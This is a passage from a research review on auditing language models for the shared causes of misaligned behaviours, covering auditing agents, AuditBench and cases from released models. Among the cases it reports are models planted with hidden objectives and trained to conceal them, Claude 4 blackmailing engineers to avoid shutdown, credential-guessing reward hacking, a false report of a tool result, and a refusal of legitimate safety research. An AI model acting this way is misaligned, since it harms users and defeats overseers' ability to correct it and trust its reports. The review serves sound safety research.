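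They saw the same contrast for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark of jailbreak prompts, a version of OLMo 2 7B trained on the original data scored 0.792. The score was 0.784 whether the researchers deleted the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal or the ones that supposedly discouraged it. When they instead replaced the responses in the encouraging examples with refusals, the score rose to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for rewriting random examples.

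Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when deleting examples does little. This helps with repairing a model but not much with finding a shared cause, because rewriting an example shows what the model could learn from that prompt, not what it did learn from the original. If deleting an example changes nothing, either it wasn't a cause or other examples taught the same thing, and only deleting larger groups can distinguish these cases.

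### Online reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder still when the model writes its own training data. In online reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Aims such as pleasing a grader could plausibly form at this stage. To test attribution in this setting, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B to use the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". A short warm-up introduced the association, and then some of the answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus during early training.

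In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded answers and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing. So the training data contained a cause for attribution to find. Around 40% of the answers selected by several gradient methods were among the rewarded ones, compared with 9% by chance. This may not mean that the methods found the cause, because ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behavior, did about equally well.

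The reason is that the training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If all of them get the same score, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. The planted bonus created differences in score, and therefore large gradients, so the attribution methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all. In an audit of many behaviors, those steps would rank at the top for every behavior, and the lists would overlap heavily even if the behaviors had no shared cause.

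Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each answer separately and corrected for fluency, because the trained model assigns higher probability to answers with the planted word. The table gives the probability that a method ranks an answer with the word above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training run | Gradient's similarity to the behavior | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
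| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The three runs differed only in their random seed, yet they support different conclusions about which measure works. Even sampling new answers from the second run's model lowered its result from 0.624 to 0.526. Studies of attribution in reinforcement learning usually report a single run, so a published result could be due to luck.

In every run, the gradient of the planted word's own tokens partly aligned with the gradient of the behavior (cosine similarity 0.11 to 0.30), as long as Nautiyal measured the behavior in real answers where the word occurred. Over a whole answer, the other tokens obscured the few relevant ones. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole answers for habits that take up a sentence, such as an appeal to vote. An aim that affects the entire answer may have no such passage to score.

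## Do AI auditing agents report the cause or a list of behaviors?

Someone has to work out what features, directions and influential training examples have in common before they can explain a model, and AI agents now do some of that work. So far, these agents mostly report single behaviors. They have sometimes named the cause behind a whole cluster, but usually after finding text that nearly stated it. AuditBench, a large benchmark for comparing the agents' tools, can't measure whether agents are getting better at finding shared causes, because each of its models has only one planted behavior.

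### The answer key matters

Suppose two auditors examine the RM-sycophancy model. One reports that the model adds chocolate to recipes, cites populations and urges people to vote. The other reports that the model does whatever it believes graders rate highly, but doesn't mention any specific habits. A judge compares both reports with an answer key. Only the first auditor succeeds if the key is "adds chocolate to recipes", and only the second succeeds if it is "exploits reward models".

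An agent's success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which answers counted as correct. A developer could use a list of three behaviors to train those behaviors away, and could use a report of the cause to anticipate behaviors that nobody has seen yet.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on the original RM-sycophancy game, which an agent wins by uncovering the model's hidden goal. Under realistic conditions, a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had an outer agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

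Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. If agents succeeded independently, at least one of four would solve the game $1-0.87^4\approx 43\%$ of the time, and at least one of ten would 75% of the time. So either the agents tend to fail together, or the outer agent often overlooks a correct report. Pooling could also help in a way that matters more here, because an agent that reads about chocolate in one report and voting in another might notice a connection that neither investigator could see. One could test this by pooling only reports that failed to name the cause.

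One of Anthropic's examples shows how an agent can get stuck on individual behaviors. The agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it and wrote "BINGO!" It had found a real symptom, but nothing about bottled water suggests a connection to reward models. An agent prone to fixation could easily spend the rest of its investigation testing drink recommendations instead of looking for the cause.

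Anthropic found that interpretability and semantic search, which retrieves training data by meaning, were key to winning the auditing game. Both may have worked by helping agents find incriminating training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional documents about reward models. They worry that the first SAE served mainly as a complicated way to search for such data. The documents describe the biases and attribute them to reward models, so an agent that finds these documents can read most of the cause instead of inferring it from behavior.

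Anthropic also warns that it used this game both to develop the agent and to test it. It took steps to avoid overfitting, but the agent may still do worse than 13% and 42% on an unfamiliar model.

### Scoring the cause and the behaviors separately

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a newer agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. They asked it for the root cause of the model's misalignment and as many resulting behaviors as it could find.

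Their new tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary text. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

This formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable. But both models first train on imagined descriptions, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would be processing as it read a passage, and a penalty during later training helps keep $z$ readable.

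With an NLA, agents could identify the root cause without access to training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and applied the NLA to the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions labeled the behavior as a known reward-model bias. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of behaviors agents found, so a benchmark that counted only behaviors would have missed most of the NLA's value.

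SAEs did not reliably help agents find the cause in any setup. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Neither the SAE's nor the NLA's training text included the fictional documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the RM-sycophancy model, which had already learned from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that text descriptions are inherently better than features at representing a cause.

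The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. An auditor who chose the later layer would have found a list of behaviors.

The agents sometimes did better with access to only the pretraining corpus, which contained the fictional documents, than with access to all the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents expect misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so they search there first. With only the pretraining corpus, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA did not improve their results in this setting.

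*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA, four to five times the rate of the baselines. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42% because the agent and setup were different.

A report can also win under the grading rule without showing the cause. It wins if it establishes that the model knows of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the fictional Oxford study. A model that had read the documents but never learned to act on them would also know this. To show that an aim to please graders drives the habits, an agent would need further evidence, such as the model's response to a new preference or the effect of an intervention.

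### What AuditBench measures

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They taught each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or hardcoding the expected test results for impossible programming problems. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalized confessions. Combining these options gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

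The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrowed its findings to at most ten guesses. It succeeded if a judge model classified any of them as capturing the planted behavior. The full comparison had 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

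| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages with generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. A second AI model writes these openings in batches of 20 or 100. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the success rate reached 86.6% with the weaker concealment training. Those models had learned to predict texts about their own planted behavior, so text completion may simply reproduce some of that text. As in the RM-sycophancy game, the most useful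 method seems to be one that recovers a written description of the answer.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. When one model was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, the agent found the behavior in 14 of 16 runs.

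The SAE tool's feature filter could hinder a search for a shared cause. To reduce noise, a judge model rejected groups of features about AI systems themselves, such as model identity or capabilities. This is sensible if the hidden behavior is about animals or Russia, but in the RM-sycophancy model it might well discard features for reward models and keep the one for chocolate.

A poor result may reflect a tool's implementation more than the limits of that type of tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a different direction and steering method. On the models trained on documents, the agent succeeded about 83–91% of the time, compared with 35–39% with the original tool. SAEs might also do better with different filters, but nobody has shown this on AuditBench.

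### From evidence to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They gave a judge model the tool's output and the true behavior, and asked whether the output would help an auditor who didn't already know the behavior. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often don't use good tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. When they could force the opening words of an answer, they often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a shorter account of AuditBench that agents often use a tool only 5–10 times before going back to ordinary chat. Generating many prompts automatically helps because it does the repeated prompting for them.

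A noisy tool can also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often falsely reported being misaligned, and the agent then investigated false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behavior, such as self-preservation.

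The last explanation is that recognizing good evidence is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw them but asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

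This last problem should be worse for a shared cause, because the agent has to make the same kind of inference twice. It must first infer behaviors from features or transcripts, and then infer what the behaviors involving chocolate, Kotlin and voting have in common. A stronger agent would probably do better at both steps than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, but AuditBench would measure improvement only on the first step.

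### One planted behavior per model

AuditBench describes a few of its behaviors partly as motives. For example, it describes one model as secretly wanting users to become attached to it and steering conversations accordingly. But the judge gives a single yes or no, with no separate score for the motive. The benchmark also has no model in which one learned thing produces several planted behaviors, so it can't measure whether an agent recovers a shared cause.

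The agent's instructions could even work against reporting a shared cause. They tell the agent to "scope the quirks as narrowly as possible" and warn that over-broad descriptions earn no credit. This prevents vague guesses from succeeding when there is one specific behavior to find, but on the RM-sycophancy model it would favor ten separate habits over one statement about graders. In the final step, the agent is told to consider whether some guesses are variations of the same quirk, but only to help it choose which ones to keep.

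Some later tests used models with several planted behaviors, but the behaviors were unrelated. Shenoy and colleagues trained models with one harmful behavior and up to two distractor behaviors. They also applied their introspection adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose, one of which also had distractor behaviors. The adapter reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models not trained to underperform, but it did not identify the specific behavior. Models with distractors would be useful controls in a test of shared causes, because an agent that claimed to find one cause behind all their behaviors would be wrong.

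On AuditBench, agents with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in that study. The lead may be smaller now, because the best black-box tool reached 58.0% after Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the data for some of their models, retrained them and repeated their experiments. The adapter's score is for single behaviors, and the adapter never identified the RM-sycophancy model's objective.

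The agent in AuditBench is also told that every model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. The test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

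### A score that rewards finding the cause

A better score would give an auditor partial credit for listing the trained behaviors and full credit for a report that predicts untrained ones. Researchers could base it on the news-article experiment with the RM-sycophancy model. In each case, an article describes a new preference held by reward models or by someone else. A separate predictor model reads only the auditor's report and estimates the probability $p_k$ that the target model will act on the preference in case $k$. Researchers then run the target and record $y_k = 1$ if it acts on the preference and $y_k = 0$ if it doesn't.

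Let $q_k$ be the predictor's estimate without the report, and $S$ the fraction of trained behaviors that the report correctly names. The score could be

$$\text{score}=1-(1-0.3\,S)\,\frac{\sum_k(p_k-y_k)^2}{\sum_k(q_k-y_k)^2}.$$

A report that lists every behavior but doesn't improve the predictions scores 0.3. A report that leads to perfect predictions scores 1, whether or not it lists any behaviors. A report that makes the predictions worse can score below zero.

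Suppose half the preferences belong to reward models, the target acts on exactly those, and the predictor without a report gives every case a probability of 0.5.

| Report | Probability given to graders' preferences | Probability given to others' preferences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 26 of the 52 biases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Lists all 52 biases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| "Does whatever it believes graders rate highly" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
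| "Acts on any preference it reads about" | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.64 |
| Lists all 52 biases and adds the same wrong cause | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.15 |

The score would also work for a model with 52 unrelated habits. Such a model would ignore all the new preferences. If an auditor reported that the habits had no common aim, the predictor would give every case a low probability, such as 0.1, and the auditor would score at least 0.96. An auditor who claimed that the model wanted to please graders would score lower. The score therefore gives auditors no reason to invent a shared cause.

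The outcomes come from the target model's behavior, not its makers' intentions. The Llama copy may never have acquired its intended objective, since it showed little special regard for reward models in the news-article test. An auditor who found and repeated the makers' description of that objective would therefore get little credit.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) uses prediction to score explanations of ordinary model behavior. A predictor reads a transcript and a proposed prompt change, then estimates whether the change would affect the behavior. The paper counts a change as having an effect if it shifts the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the shift is at most 15. That rule would be too strict here, because even in the Haiku original the extra compliance with reward models grew by only 11 points. It would be better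 to predict the rates themselves and sample enough answers to measure them accurately.

They also looked at four published cases in which an NLA had helped researchers find the cause of a behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. Similarly, a predictor given a list of the 52 biases that mentions chocolate, populations and voting might guess that the model is trying to please a grader, and the auditor would get credit for the predictor's inference. Researchers could control for this by testing the predictor with only the list of behaviors, then crediting the auditor only for the improvement when the predictor gets the full report.

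Predicting a model's behavior doesn't show how the model produces it. Two separate mechanisms could make the model act on the same preferences, and a report that described them as one would score as well as a report that correctly described two. Some test cases could therefore involve interventions. If the report attributes the aim to a particular feature, the predictor would estimate how often the model still adds chocolate or urges people to vote after researchers ablate that feature.

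## Would these tools work where nobody planted the cause?

The auditing agents were looking for things that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. There is no well-documented case yet of anyone using interpretability tools to trace several unplanned behaviors of a released model to one source and confirming it with an intervention. Planted causes are probably easier to find, partly because narrow training leaves traces that ordinary training mostly doesn't. Developers have traced some unplanned behaviors to a likely source, but mainly by comparing outputs, reviewing training data and retraining.

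### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can often tell the subject of a model's fine-tuning from its activations on completely unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations for each of the first five tokens:

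$$\bar\delta_j=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big].$$

They read this vector in two main ways. They steered the fine-tuned model with it on 20 ordinary prompts. They also used a method called Patchscope, inserting the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats several words in turn and recording which words the model predicted next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investing". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke, it gave investment tips.

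They tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to describe each model's fine-tuning, and a grader model scored each description from 1 to 5.

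| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent could score 2 on an emergently misaligned model just by naming the subject of the training data or noticing that the advice was bad. It did not have to connect bad medical advice with, say, a wish to rule the world. The 91% therefore mostly measures how often agents found the training topic, which is much easier than finding a shared cause.

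Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ and replaced it with the same component from the original model. The fine-tuned model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary web text.

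Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. With the mixing, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn much of what it is trained on even when the trace is too faint for an agent to use.

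Broad chat training left little or no trace, which is a reason to discount some of the successes on test models. These include the "chocolate" and "Kotlin" tokens found in the Llama copy, whose training documents all concerned the same fictional study. The way researchers plant a behavior matters too, as AuditBench's comparison of training methods suggests.

### What changes in ordinary training

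Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o at OpenAI had several of the same advantages, and they call it "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew about the misbehavior, a grader model could easily recognize it, and an existing set of prompts brought it out without much sampling. They could also compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning run. Since the fine-tuning data was narrow and the misbehavior prominent, they expected the representation of the misbehavior to be among the largest changes.

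The list of behaviors may be the hardest of these advantages to replace. Wang and colleagues tried part of their search without the 44 misalignment prompts, instead ranking features by how much their activity had increased on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor could have read descriptions of those 100 features and become suspicious. But the steering step requires knowing which misbehavior to count, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well an unsupervised version would work. The ranking also used the data that caused the problem, and in ordinary training such data is scattered among everything else.

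Ordinary training also changes many things at once, such as tone, refusals, coding and tool use. If it makes 100 equally large changes at right angles to each other, the overall difference is their sum and has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each one, so steering with it would reveal little about any of them. If one change is much larger than the rest, the overall difference will mostly reflect that change, which may well be harmless.

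A clean before-and-after pair may matter less than expected. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning. On models with five different false facts, the agents did about as well as before. But the narrow fine-tuning came last and dominated the difference. An unwanted objective that formed early, or gradually over several stages, might not stand out this way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution method needs only one model, but it starts from pairs of good and bad answers, so someone must already have noticed the behavior.

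Long training could also change a model so much that an SAE fitted to an earlier version no longer describes it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that crosscoders may then be necessary. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites several studies in which SAEs trained on a pretrained model typically worked well on the post-trained one. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. If so, the causes of unplanned behaviors will often be concepts that an older SAE already contains.

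A dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss something new that is rarely active. If it explains 95% of the variance, a new objective could be in the remaining 5%. Auditors could check for this by comparing its reconstruction error on transcripts that show the odd behaviors with its error on ordinary transcripts.

### Two objectives at once

Test models usually have one planted objective, but ordinary training could leave a model with several. Suppose researchers plant two, one to please graders and one to keep the user talking. Each shifts the activations by one unit along its own direction, $u_g$ or $u_k$, and the directions are at right angles. Both objectives are active in every conversation, so, ignoring everything else,

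$$h=u_g+u_k.$$

The objective of pleasing graders drives the model to put chocolate in recipes, and the objective of keeping the user talking drives it to end answers with needless questions. Each objective supplies half of the drive to praise the user. As in the earlier toy example, each behavior's rate rises linearly from 2% with no drive to 40% with full drive. It is also 2% when the drive is negative.

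| Direction removed | Chocolate | Needless questions | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| $u_g$ | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| $u_k$ | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Average of the two | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Impure "grader" direction | 2% | 8.1% | 2.8% |

A researcher who compares this model with the original gets $u_g+u_k$, which points along the average of the two directions. Ablating it removes all three behaviors, because the activations lie entirely along it. In the earlier example of ten separate quirks, ablation showed that the direction was only an average, but it can't show that here because the two objectives are always active together. The researcher would report one cause, which would pass the tests of activity and joint change.

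The last row shows how one objective can get credit for the other's effects. Suppose the researcher contrasts prompts that tell the model to please a grader with prompts that tell it to ignore the grader. If the model expects graders to like engaging answers, the resulting direction will contain some of both objectives, such as $0.8u_g+0.6u_k$. The activations extend 1.4 units along this direction, so ablating it leaves

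$$h'=-0.12\,u_g+0.16\,u_k.$$

The needless questions nearly disappear, although the aim to please graders has nothing to do with them.

To separate the objectives, the researcher needs a situation where only one is active. A program could send the model thousands of recipe requests, so that there is no user to keep talking. If this turns off the second objective, the activations are just $u_g$. Ablating the average direction then removes only half of the remaining objective, and the chocolate rate falls from 40% to 21%. If a single cause lay along that direction, the rate would fall to 2%. Researchers who planted the objectives would know to try this, but an auditor of an ordinary model would have to guess which situations to compare.

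### Cases from released models

Developers increasingly need to do this kind of work on their own products. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviors as one of the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. The published cases vary a lot in how well they establish a cause.

The best-supported case concerns Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have generalized badly from other training, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favor the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, so they think that when the model had tools and a dramatic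 situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

They tested this by training models on additional data. The rates below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios that invite blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
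| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is the most informative. It involves no tools, and the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, yet it reduced misbehavior as much as a dataset 28 times its size made of scenarios similar to the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate assessment of misaligned behavior. Training on scenarios similar to the test can therefore suppress a symptom while leaving more of the underlying problem in place.

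A remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. Teaching a model good ethical reasoning could reduce blackmail even if an accidental reward had caused it. Kutasov and colleagues reply that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in their baseline run, which is evidence against a harmful reward at that stage. They also have more direct evidence about pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

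*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the same explanation with a controlled experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining data increased misalignment, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment shows that stories about AI can affect how aligned a model is, but it does not measure how much of Claude 4's behavior they explain.

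There is therefore moderately strong evidence that the blackmail, sabotage and framing share a source, but it comes from retraining and doesn't identify any internal representation. One could look for a direction that represents "an AI character in a dramatic story", ablate it in Claude Sonnet 4, and see whether all three behaviors become rarer.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for this personality scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

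The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI believes later models then learned the habit from earlier models' answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This shows why a clean before-and-after pair can be hard to get, because the "before" model may already have the habit and pass it on through its answers.

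OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the data, but it reports no matched training run to confirm that the reward caused the creature words. Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but most had appeared under that personality, so they would have fallen even if the reward had played no role. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, used creature words more often again, although it never had the personality. The explanation is convincing for creature words, but these are arguably a single verbal habit. To test for a broader shared cause, OpenAI could train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward, then compare their use of creature words and their other playful habits.

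Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, leaves a similar gap. Some training environments in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials, and related forms of cheating spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs, but a later model will differ in many other ways, so better behavior there would be only weak evidence that those environments caused the cheating. Goodfire did retrain a matched model in its OLMo 2 test, but only for one behavior.

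Sometimes there is no shared cause. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of one version of GPT-4o to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025). One behavior can thus have several causes, and removing any one of them might help only a little.

Interpretability tools played a larger role in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they explained each behavior separately. In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and copied that answer into its report. The deception features became active after the false report, apparently because the model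 then recognized it as misleading.

In another case, the model refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Features for harmful requests and deception were active here too, but on the user's message, before the model began to answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one. An early version also answered some English messages in Russian, Arabic or other languages because it had inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language.

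The timing of the deception features suggests that a tendency to deceive did not cause both the false report and the refusals. In the false report, the features became active after the behavior, and in the refusals, they represented the user's request. An auditor who looked only for features active in several odd behaviors could easily have concluded that a tendency to deceive explained both. Steering or ablating the features in both situations would be a stronger test. If these explanations are right, suppressing the features should make the model less likely to refuse the research requests but should not stop it from reporting 491.
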